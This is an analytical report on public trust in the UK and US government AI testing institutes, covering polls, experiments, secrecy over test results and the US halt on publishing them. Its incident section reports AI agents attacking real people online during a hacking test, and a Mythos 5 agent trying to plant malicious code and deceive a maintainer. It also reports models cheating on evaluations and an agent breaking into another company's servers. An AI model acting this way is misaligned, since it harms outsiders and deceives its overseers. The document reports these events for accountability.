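Independent experts come first in both columns, but companies and the government change places. This is probably because Gallup asked about companies testing their own products, which is an obvious conflict of interest, whereas Fathom asked about guardrails in general, where companies' technical knowledge counts in their favour. The Quinnipiac poll a year later found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone could think a company knows how to make its model safe and still doubt that its leaders will do so.

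Fathom reports in its summary that only 35% trust the federal government to govern AI, but in its detailed results that figure is for elected officials, and 42% trust federal agencies. The 42% figure is the better comparison for CAISI, which is part of a federal agency, NIST, though nobody asked about NIST itself. Fathom also promotes independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI companies, so it benefits from a finding that people prefer independent experts. But Gallup, whose sponsor doesn't have the same interest, found a bigger lead for independent experts.

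It isn't clear what respondents mean by "independent". The word could describe a government scientist who has no shares in an AI company but isn't independent of ministers, or a private auditor who is independent of ministers but may depend on fees from the companies it audits. Fathom's wording pointed people away from government by describing the experts as "including those from groups representing the public interest". Neither survey shows whether people would count AISI's staff as independent experts or as government.

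Fathom's focus groups give some idea of why people hesitate about government. Participants thought that it moved too slowly and that legislators didn't understand AI. A specialist institute with technical staff is a reasonable answer to the complaint about expertise. It's a weaker answer to doubts about whether government and technology companies can cooperate, which voluntary testing depends on. Fathom found that only 43% were confident that the two could work together on guardrails, while 47% were not.

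Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* in March and April 2025, using a panel run by RAND, a research organisation. 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or higher out of ten, and 48% gave it a ten. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Over half of those who picked an institution chose a multinational or public-private partnership.

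Managing and operating an AI system is a much bigger job than testing it, so this doesn't show that Americans would reject a government tester. In the regression, each extra point in how important people rated monitoring went with roughly 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", about 12% higher odds of choosing the US government, and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. People who care more about oversight therefore lean toward public bodies, especially multinational ones. A network of national institutes that test models together might suit them better than CAISI alone, though nobody has asked them about one.

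Trust also seems to depend on which party holds the White House. In Fathom's survey, taken under President Trump, 50% of Republicans trusted federal agencies to ensure guardrails, compared with 40% of Democrats and 33% of independents. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported testing by government experts, but 62% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats supported making review compulsory. Democrats may want stronger rules but doubt the people who would currently apply them.

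An Associated Press poll in October 2026 found a similar tension among adults as a whole. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). If trust in CAISI follows trust in the president, an election could raise or lower it without any change in the quality of CAISI's tests.

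Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of American and British research, found broad support for regulating AI but little trust in governments or companies to do it well on their own.

### British opinion

British polls find similar support for compulsory testing. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants strict limits on the development of superintelligence, commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by AISI and 74% supported making AISI a regulator. The public therefore seems to want AISI to have more power than it does now.

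Naming AISI may not have affected the answers much. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a late 2025 survey of 1,928 UK adults about regulation, in which 82% also supported mandatory safety testing. The survey was run by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society. The matching figures could be a coincidence, since the surveys were nearly a year apart and used different questions. MLex's *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows* reports similar support for requiring AI products to be tested for harm before release.

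Other results from the Ada Lovelace poll are less favourable to a state institute. While 89% said it was important to regulate AI independently, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating. AISI is part of the government and relies on the technology sector for access to models. People who hold both views would probably want to know how far ministers and developers can influence AISI's work before they felt reassured by its tests.

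When the survey set safety against speed, 89% of respondents agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are "proved to be safe". If respondents meant "proved" literally, no test AISI currently runs could satisfy them, since AISI doesn't certify models as safe. Parker uses the results to argue for binding regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute supports such regulation, so it too has an interest in the results.

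### Predicted and measured reassurance

The evidence that oversight would reassure people is usually their own prediction that it would. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed more than 3,500 UK residents. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. According to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*, over 75% wanted the government or independent regulators, not private companies alone, to oversee AI safety.

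People's predictions of their own feelings are weak evidence of how they will actually feel. Someone who thinks AI needs regulating has a reason to answer yes, whatever they would feel once the law was in force. The question was also about laws, which can stop a company from doing something, so the answers give little reason to think that voluntary tests that can't be enforced would have the same effect.

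The Annenberg survey offers a rough check on real feelings because it interviewed mostly the same people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. CAISI announced its latest testing agreements with developers between the two rounds. The share of people saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a rise small enough to be chance. That share might have fallen if the announcement had persuaded many people that the government was dealing with AI. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, which could also be chance.

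This is a weak test, because Anthropic's alarming announcement of Mythos and plenty of other AI news came in the same period, and many respondents may never have heard of the agreements. But it does rule out a large and visible increase in reassurance.

### What experiments have found

Experiments are better suited to this question because researchers can give different information to randomly chosen groups and compare their reactions. Several have tested the effects of information about AI safeguards, and their results conflict.

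The most encouraging evidence concerns certification labels. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. In the survey, a label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. The effect was larger where the stakes were high, so tests might help reassure people about dangerous systems. But the interviews suggested that labels could do more to ease worries about privacy and data protection than doubts about how well the system worked.

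This result may not apply to state testing. A label means that an auditor checked a product and found that it met a standard. AISI and CAISI don't issue such labels, so news that one of them tested a model might not have the same effect. The experiment also shows that a label can raise trust, but not that the trust was deserved, since a label on a badly audited system might have raised it just as much.

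Evidence from Belgium is less encouraging. Kleizen and colleagues (2023), in *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?*, ran two online experiments in which they told members of the public about safeguards on government AI projects, such as compliance with the law, limits on data collection, human involvement in decisions and technical robustness. The information had little or no effect on people's trust in the projects or their support for them. People's existing views of government, AI and privacy were much better predictors.

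The Belgian participants were judging AI that a government used itself. A state that tests a private company's model might be more believable because it isn't defending its own project. But a short statement that a model has been tested is much like the information Kleizen and colleagues supplied, and arguably vaguer. Their list of specific safeguards hardly changed anyone's mind, so a bare announcement of a test may not either, particularly among people who distrust the government making it.

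The studies' results may conflict partly because a label is easier to understand than a description of safeguards. People can grasp a label's verdict at a glance, but a description leaves them to work out how much safer the system is. If so, careful testers face a problem, because the form of communication that raises trust most easily also explains the least. But the studies differed in too many other ways to establish this, including who ran the AI and what it was for.

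Information about AI can also reduce trust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran an experiment in Britain using short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some versions people provided the service, and in others AI helped. Some of the AI versions stressed efficiency, while others stressed that the AI's decisions were hard to assess, that the government would find it difficult to go back to working without it, or that citizens would struggle to challenge a decision.

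Descriptions of efficient AI raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions stressed the problems, both fell sharply. This happened across all three services. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which a government gains support from AI that works well but later loses that support as people notice how little control they have left.

The experiment involved no AI testing, so it doesn't show that testing lowers trust. But it does suggest a difficulty for an honest testing institute. AISI has to explain that models are hard to assess, that its methods are immature and that its staff keep finding ways past safeguards. These statements resemble the descriptions that reduced trust. An institute that reported only its competence might be less honest but more reassuring, at least for a while.

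Some loss of trust may be the right response to learning about a real problem. The more important question for a tester that finds a fault and then checks the repair is whether people would trust government more if it explained both the weakness and what it had done about it. Wuttke and colleagues sensibly recommend that policymakers explain openly how they are dealing with these problems, but the results from descriptions that stressed the problems don't show that doing so would restore trust.

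### The missing experiment

A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could describe the same new model to several randomly chosen groups, varying only one sentence. One group would read nothing about testing. Another would read that a government institute had tested the model, a third that the institute had found no serious hazard, and a fourth that it had found a hazard that the developer then fixed. Everyone would estimate how dangerous the model was and say whether they would use it.

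The group that read only that a test took place would be the most informative. By Bayes' rule, learning only this should leave their estimate of the danger unchanged, while news of a pass should lower the third group's. If both groups' estimates fell by the same amount, people would be treating "tested" as "passed", and the extra reassurance would be unjustified. Some readers might instead assume that the developer had fixed whatever the testers found, so the researchers could ask whether they had made that assumption.

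Pollsters could use an existing method to find out whether a government test reassures people in one party more than the other. In its June survey, Verasight randomly varied whether a question about a policy on AI companies' stock mentioned Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed it. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, and among Republicans it dropped from 59% to 48%. A similar survey could easily name a testing institute instead of the senator.

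There also appears to be no published figure for how many people have heard of AISI or CAISI. ControlAI's poll shows that Britons support testing by AISI when a pollster brings it up, but not how many already knew of it. The AI Policy Institute's question about putting CAISI into law began by explaining what CAISI does and where it sits in government. Even after that explanation, 20% of voters and 29% of independents were unsure.

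Public awareness of AI testing institutes is probably low. In the Annenberg survey, 24% of American adults had heard little or nothing about AI, and a small testing centre inside a measurement agency must be far less familiar. Most people are unlikely to read an institute's reports, so any reassurance they get from its work will usually come through a news story, a minister's speech or a developer's announcement that a government had tested its model.

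## What do the institutes publish, and why is the rest confidential?

AISI publishes some of its test results but keeps the rest, and most details of its methods, confidential. Since 2024 it has moved from reporting on unnamed models to naming them, sometimes within days of their announcement. But its published results still reveal far more about what a model can do with its safeguards switched off than about how well the safeguards work. Some secrecy is easy to defend because a complete test report could help an attacker or spoil the test, but those reasons mostly justify hiding methods. The usual reason for hiding a conclusion would be the fear that developers will stop cooperating, which is much harder to reconcile with a promise of public confidence.

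Most of the evidence comes from Britain. In the United States, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

### AISI's publication record

In February 2024, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it would publish "a select portion" of its results, subject to restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests (AI Safety Institute, 2024). This rule lets AISI choose which results to publish. It doesn't commit AISI to publishing every serious finding, for example, or a result for every model it tests before release.

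Six publications show how AISI has applied the rule:

| Publication | Did it name the model? | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, May 2024 | No | After release (the models were already public) |
| Report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Yes | Four weeks after release |
| Report on OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | Yes | About two weeks after release |
| Frontier AI Trends Report, December 2025 | It covered trends across many models | Roughly two months after the newest models it covered |
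| Findings on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Six days after the announcement, with the model still closed to the public |
| Report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Yes | The month after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch |

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024) reports results from tests run the month before. AISI's *Our fourth progress report* lists the areas tested as hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. AISI anonymised the models, so readers could learn roughly how capable leading models were but not which ones to worry about. For example, in the 2024 account of AISI's approach, testers using basic prompts immediately got past a model's safeguards and obtained help with a task that could be put to harmful use. This is alarming, but because AISI didn't name the model, every developer could suppose it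 was someone else's.

AISI wrote its reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with its American counterpart. It described both as pre-deployment evaluations, but they were published after the models were released. The developers could use the findings when deciding whether to release the models, but the public had no access to them until afterwards. A report published two or four weeks after release is still useful to people who will be using the model for months, but it's too late to help anyone argue against the release.

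Naming models did not become routine after the o1 report. Developers released many models over the next eleven months, but no title or summary in the AI Security Institute's list of blog posts names one as the subject of a test until a post of 26 November 2025 on alignment tests of three Claude models.

The Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of tests and covers language models released from 2022 to October 2025. The AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted it to give people a shared understanding of where AI capabilities are and where they are heading. It helps readers judge whether AI in general is becoming more dangerous, but it is much less help in deciding whether to trust a particular product. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung called the report the most robust public evidence yet from a government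 body on how fast AI is advancing. The same announcement said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, a reassurance that lasted about eight months.

The Mythos Preview findings are probably the best example of a timely and informative result. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, a kind no model had solved before April 2025. The model also finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, completing 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. AISI limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended" networks that an attacker had already got into, and warned that its simulations might be easier targets than real networks.

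In the AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, both models broke into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI also disclosed that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, which it might have left out if it only wanted an impressive headline.

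However, AISI ran these tests with the models' hacking safeguards disabled. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on. So the report shows that the safeguards have a lot of hacking ability to block, but not whether they can block it. Judging by titles and summaries, none of AISI's 2026 posts about a named American model reports how well the public version's safeguards work. Nearly all of them deal with hacking or with models acting outside their instructions. None names a general-purpose model in connection with chemical or biological weapons, and no post since the list began names a Google model.

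Public sources don't show how much testing goes unpublished. Up to 26 October 2026, six posts on the list named a particular American model as the subject of an evaluation, excluding posts about a security incident that summer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the science department's annual report for the claim that AISI's pre-deployment tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. There is clearly a lot of work that the public can't see, but comparing these two figures wouldn't show how much, because one test might find twenty vulnerabilities and another none. AISI also said in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to test every released model, so it may never have tested some of those missing from the list.

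Readers can't tell how significant a missing report is unless they know what share of results AISI withholds. A yearly count of models tested and results published would give them that share without revealing anything about any particular model.

### Which secrets are worth keeping?

A test's method includes the questions, the attacks that worked and the software the testers used. Its conclusion is how capable the model is, or how long the model's safeguards lasted. A good reason to keep the method confidential often doesn't justify withholding the conclusion.

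**Dangerous technical detail.** If testers find a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, nobody outside the institute and the developer needs to see the prompt or the answer. This is the strongest reason for secrecy, but it justifies withholding much less than a whole report. AISI reported how often Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack, but didn't give readers the means to repeat it.

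Sometimes a conclusion alone can help an attacker. Someone who reads that a model's biology safeguards fail within an hour knows where to look. Software security has long had a compromise, where whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first and the public later, once there has been time to fix it. In September 2025 AISI published work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how far that approach suits AI safeguards. The approach would justify a delay in reporting an adverse finding, meaning one that points to a credible hazard in an identifiable model, but not permanent silence unless the flaw were impossible to fix, as may be the case for models whose weights anyone can download.

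AISI doesn't seem to treat all attack methods as confidential. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended systems, presumably because it judged that the research would help defenders more than attackers. An institute that has made that judgement about a working technique needs a specific argument for withholding a mere score.

One reason for confidentiality is to protect trade secrets. An unreleased model is commercially sensitive because competitors would like to know that it exists, when it will launch and how good it is. This justifies withholding both conclusions and methods before the announcement, but most of the justification disappears on launch day. Since AISI's researchers don't learn how developers train their top models, they should have few training secrets to give away. They may know how a safeguard works, though,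 and a developer can reasonably want that kept private.

Developers may also describe an embarrassing result as commercially sensitive because it could drive customers away, but that harm is different from exposing a trade secret. A restaurant's recipe is a trade secret, but a hygiene inspector's finding of mice in the kitchen isn't, even if publishing either would hurt the restaurant. If "proprietary" in AISI's 2024 rule covers only trade secrets, the rule lets AISI publish most of its conclusions. AISI hasn't said publicly how it interprets the word.

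AISI has to keep some test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Examiners also keep questions private before an exam, but they still publish grades. AISI already makes some of its testing material public. It has given away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, since April 2024, and has released dozens of tests along with it while holding others back.

Hiding results from the public does little to stop a developer from training against a test, because the developer gets feedback from AISI anyway. If detailed feedback lets a company tune its model to the test, the remedy is to tell the company less or to change the test. However, anything AISI publishes about a test may eventually end up in some model's training data.

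There is also an argument for publishing more about methods. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A reader who sees only a success rate can't tell whether the testers checked for this. Outside experts could judge a score much better if they knew the type of task, the number of attempts, the computing power allowed and the checks for cheating. Institutes can publish these details without giving away the questions.

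Confidentiality may also keep developers willing to cooperate. Testing is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes what AISI publishes could refuse next time. Its next model might then go untested, which would be worse for the public than a confidential test. Ministers and security agencies would lose too. This is a serious argument, and the only one of the four that applies directly to conclusions.

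An institute that withholds results to protect its access to developers' models will tend to withhold the ones that ought to worry people, since no developer will withdraw from testing because an institute praised its safeguards. What it publishes will therefore look better than its full record. Unlike secrecy unrelated to the findings, this selection makes the published results misleading unless readers know about it and adjust.

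It's unclear how much developers would punish institutes for candour. AISI published an unflattering account of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 4 August 2026, and four weeks later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without having given AISI access to it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models. The timing looks suspicious but doesn't establish a motive. Another possible explanation is protectionism, since American bodies did get access and ITPro described fears of a "protectionist" trend among US developers. Anthropic also continued to cooperate with AISI on Mythos 5.

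OpenAI's behaviour suggests the opposite. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Two months later AISI was still able to publish tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the hacking safeguards disabled, which requires the developer's cooperation. One case each way doesn't settle much. Companies may also mind some bad findings less than others, since a report that a model is a formidable hacker also advertises its power. A report that its safeguards fail has no such benefit, and AISI's recent posts on named models include no findings of that kind. AISI could be withholding them to protect its access to models or delaying them for security reasons, and the pattern fits both explanations equally well.

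AISI needs nobody's permission to test models with downloadable weights, so the argument that confidentiality keeps companies cooperating doesn't apply to them. In 2026 it named several, including the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated that the last two were four to seven months behind comparable closed models at hacking. The public may learn more about models from companies that don't work with AISI than about models from companies that do.

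### The terms nobody can read

The agreements between AISI and the developers would show how much AISI's need for cooperation affects what it publishes. The important terms are those that determine whether a developer can see, delay or block a report before publication, and whether AISI may tell the public that a developer refused a test. Letting developers correct factual errors would be harmless, but if they could veto conclusions, every published result would have the developer's consent, and readers would need to know that to interpret the results.

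The terms of access don't appear to be public, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the relationships only in general language. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, calls AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations" meant to inform governments and help the companies strengthen their systems. In its review of 2025, AISI mentions a research partnership with Google DeepMind that allows for shared data and joint publications. It also says that the British government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with AISI, though a commitment to work together doesn't establish who decides what to publish.

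A member of the public could request the agreements under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers AISI because it is part of a government department. There seems to be no published response to such a request. People have used the Act to ask about AISI's other activities, and DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) records a request about who was invited to a conference AISI was holding in San Francisco, what its budget was and how it used public money. The department replied within a week and released part of the information.

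A request for the agreements would be harder, but it would force the government to state its reason for secrecy. The Act has separate exemptions for commercial interests, national security and information supplied in confidence. Under the first two, officials must weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest and can release a document with parts removed. The confidentiality exemption has no such test written into it, although the law of confidence allows a public interest defence. A clause on who controls publication contains no weapon design or model code, so officials would probably have to justify withholding it by arguing that a developer expected confidentiality.

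### AISI reports its own failure

In August 2026 AISI had to decide what to publish about a failure of its own. On 28 July its security team had noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AI agents had been using the open internet to act against real people and organisations, which was not part of their task. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and published an account a week later.

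The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it. That person refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that several actions nearly succeeded and that stopping them depended on someone being alert.

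AISI acknowledged that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, which it says was common practice, and that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, although agents also misbehaved in runs without the mistake. The runs had no purpose-built monitoring, and the activity went on for up to three days before a general security alert detected it. AISI conceded that it had earlier judged the risk of internet access acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

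The AI Security Institute (AISI) then paused its highest-risk hacking tests. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published that day. It resumed most of its testing that week and described the work as a first phase. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

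On 23 October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a further investigation into why the model had behaved as it did. The researchers reran the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. These findings are more useful to the public than the original count because they make it harder to dismiss the incident as one model's confusion about a badly written test.

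After this episode, it is reasonable to trust AISI more to be honest but less to contain the models it tests. The episode also undermines some of the arguments for secrecy, because within a week AISI had named two developers' models in an adverse finding, given the number of runs and explained the causes, without publishing instructions for attackers.

Publishing the report drew criticism and suspicion that would not encourage a nervous official to publish another. Shepparton News carried a story presenting the report as proof of lax safeguards around the testing of agents. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' products were.

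But AISI could hardly have kept this incident quiet. The agents had left traces on GitHub, a public code-sharing website, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove them and warn the users involved. At least two outsiders had already become suspicious of the code. So the report shows that AISI will explain a failure fully when other people know something has happened, but not what it would do about a failure that stayed inside its own systems, or about a developer's failure that only AISI and the developer knew about.

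AISI also described the incident as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and the test as a "controlled evaluation". The behaviour was worth uncovering, but the evaluation wasn't well controlled, because it reached strangers on the internet. An outside reviewer might have described it differently. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carry out an independent review, though the two were still working out its scope. The investigations published in October were by AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model.

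## What happened when the United States stopped publishing its test results?

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on AI models. In August, the White House finished a framework for reviewing models before release and kept that private too. CAISI continued testing. So an American who hears that the government reviewed a new model can't find out what the reviewers found, or what they would have done about a bad result. There is a serious security case for some of this secrecy, but it justifies withholding test results much better than it justifies withholding the rules.

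### A deleted page, an order and a halt

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the following Monday the announcement was gone. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, citing Reuters, reports that visitors got an error message and later a redirect to CAISI's general website. A source told Axios that CAISI's staff were ordered to take the page down and given no explanation (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026).

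The deletion doesn't mean the agreements ended. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the Commerce Department, intelligence agencies and pro-industry factions were in a "knife fight" over AI policy at the time. That conflict is a plausible reason for the deletion, but neither the White House nor the Commerce Department would explain it on the record.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. A model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order also directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to covered models.

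The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defences. The order doesn't set how long these partners have the model before the public does, so public release may come later than the 30 days that news reports often describe as running up to it.

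The order doesn't cover what happens if the 30 days run out and the testers are still worried. It does rule out interpreting its provisions as authorising a mandatory licence. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that a developer could apparently go ahead over the government's objections, but would risk legal and financial retaliation. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected that because he thought it would stifle innovation.

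Under the order, the agencies are to give their assessments to "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, read it as giving that power to the director of the NSA. The more natural reading is that the director decides which models are covered, since that is the "determination" the text assigns to the NSA. Either way, the order doesn't provide for telling the public anything.

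The Wall Street Journal made the instruction to CAISI public on 9 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the Journal's report, describes the instruction as a pause in public reports while the administration put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave it. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally. Five months later, it had not resumed publishing.

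The order didn't require this halt. It doesn't mention CAISI or its reports, and it includes the Commerce Department only as a body to consult, through NIST's director. The classified process covers hacking ability, while CAISI also works on other dangers, including chemical weapons. Officials therefore made a separate and broader decision to stop publishing. The halt wasn't quite total, since Scale AI later published results from the chemistry test it had developed with CAISI.

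### Forty evaluations, but far fewer known reports

Some accounts of the halt exaggerate how much the public lost. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credits CAISI with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations". The figure comes from the deleted announcement, in which NIST wrote that CAISI had *completed* more than 40 evaluations. NIST did not say how many of them had been published.

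Most of CAISI's work was probably private before anyone ordered it to be. At least four published reports are easy to identify. Two are the joint reports with AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, and the others are the DeepSeek evaluations that Budd cites, dated 30 September 2025 and 1 May 2026. There may well be more, but the total is probably nowhere near 40. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that CAISI's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing.

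The DeepSeek reports were useful to readers in a way that few government tests are, since a company could act on them without knowing how AI testing works. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, and many businesses were deciding whether to build on them. CAISI put its finding of "Shortcomings and Risks" in the title of its 2025 report. According to Budd, CAISI's public work compared leading Chinese models with American ones and described significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models, which helped companies avoid unsafe products.

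The 2024 reports named the two American models they covered, but the reports Budd cites from 2025 and 2026 were about Chinese models and used American ones for comparison. This change has some innocent explanations. Assessing foreign systems is one of CAISI's official tasks, and, like AISI, it can test downloadable models without the developer's cooperation.

Still, a reader of those reports would learn what was wrong with DeepSeek's models but little about what was wrong with their American rivals, so even accurate reports could leave a lopsided impression. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes a gap in developers' own documents too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Perhaps CAISI found none worth listing, or the developers chose not to mention them. Whatever the reason,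 Americans who wanted to know what a government had found in American models had to rely on the British government.

### Rules that only the companies could read

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete but wouldn't describe its contents. People outside government had expected to see the framework, because the order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework. The official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

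The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). By their account, a covered model is closed (outsiders can't download it), has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

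The limit on employees' access may be a real safeguard, because developers often use their models internally before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that earlier governance proposals tended to overlook this internal use. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers during internal testing. The government could have used the rule to reassure people, but only if it had published it.

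The framework leaves out open models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to cover these models. Because CAISI has also stopped publishing its test results, a business choosing a Chinese open model no longer gets government reports on it, and the framework doesn't provide a government review.

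By the end of the summer, access to the main documents looked like this:

| | Who could see it | Classified? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking benchmark and threshold | Agencies, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Yes |
| Text of the framework | Agencies and invited companies | No |
| Names of the "trusted partners" | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| CAISI's unpublished results | Agencies and presumably the developers tested | Probably some of them |

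Semafor reported that officials told companies they planned a public event to promote the framework later in August. Promoting a safety process while hiding its terms is close to asking people to be reassured by the process's existence, which alone should not change anyone's mind.

In September, Trump asked the leading AI companies to sign a voluntary safety pact and do "tremendous self-policing". His administration hasn't explained how it will check that they do, according to ABC News.

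### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns and litigates against authoritarian government, tried to get the rules through the Freedom of Information Act. On 7 August it sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

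The agencies' first responses were slow. Cairncross's office said limited resources meant it would need more than 20 days to respond. The science office asked for the request to be sent a different way. The other two didn't acknowledge the request within the ten days they had to decide whether to expedite it, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order production of the records by the end of the month. Its *Complaint* (2026) disclaims any interest in classified material, including the benchmarks and thresholds. It argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that the public can't tell whether officials choose early-access partners for good reasons or as a favour.

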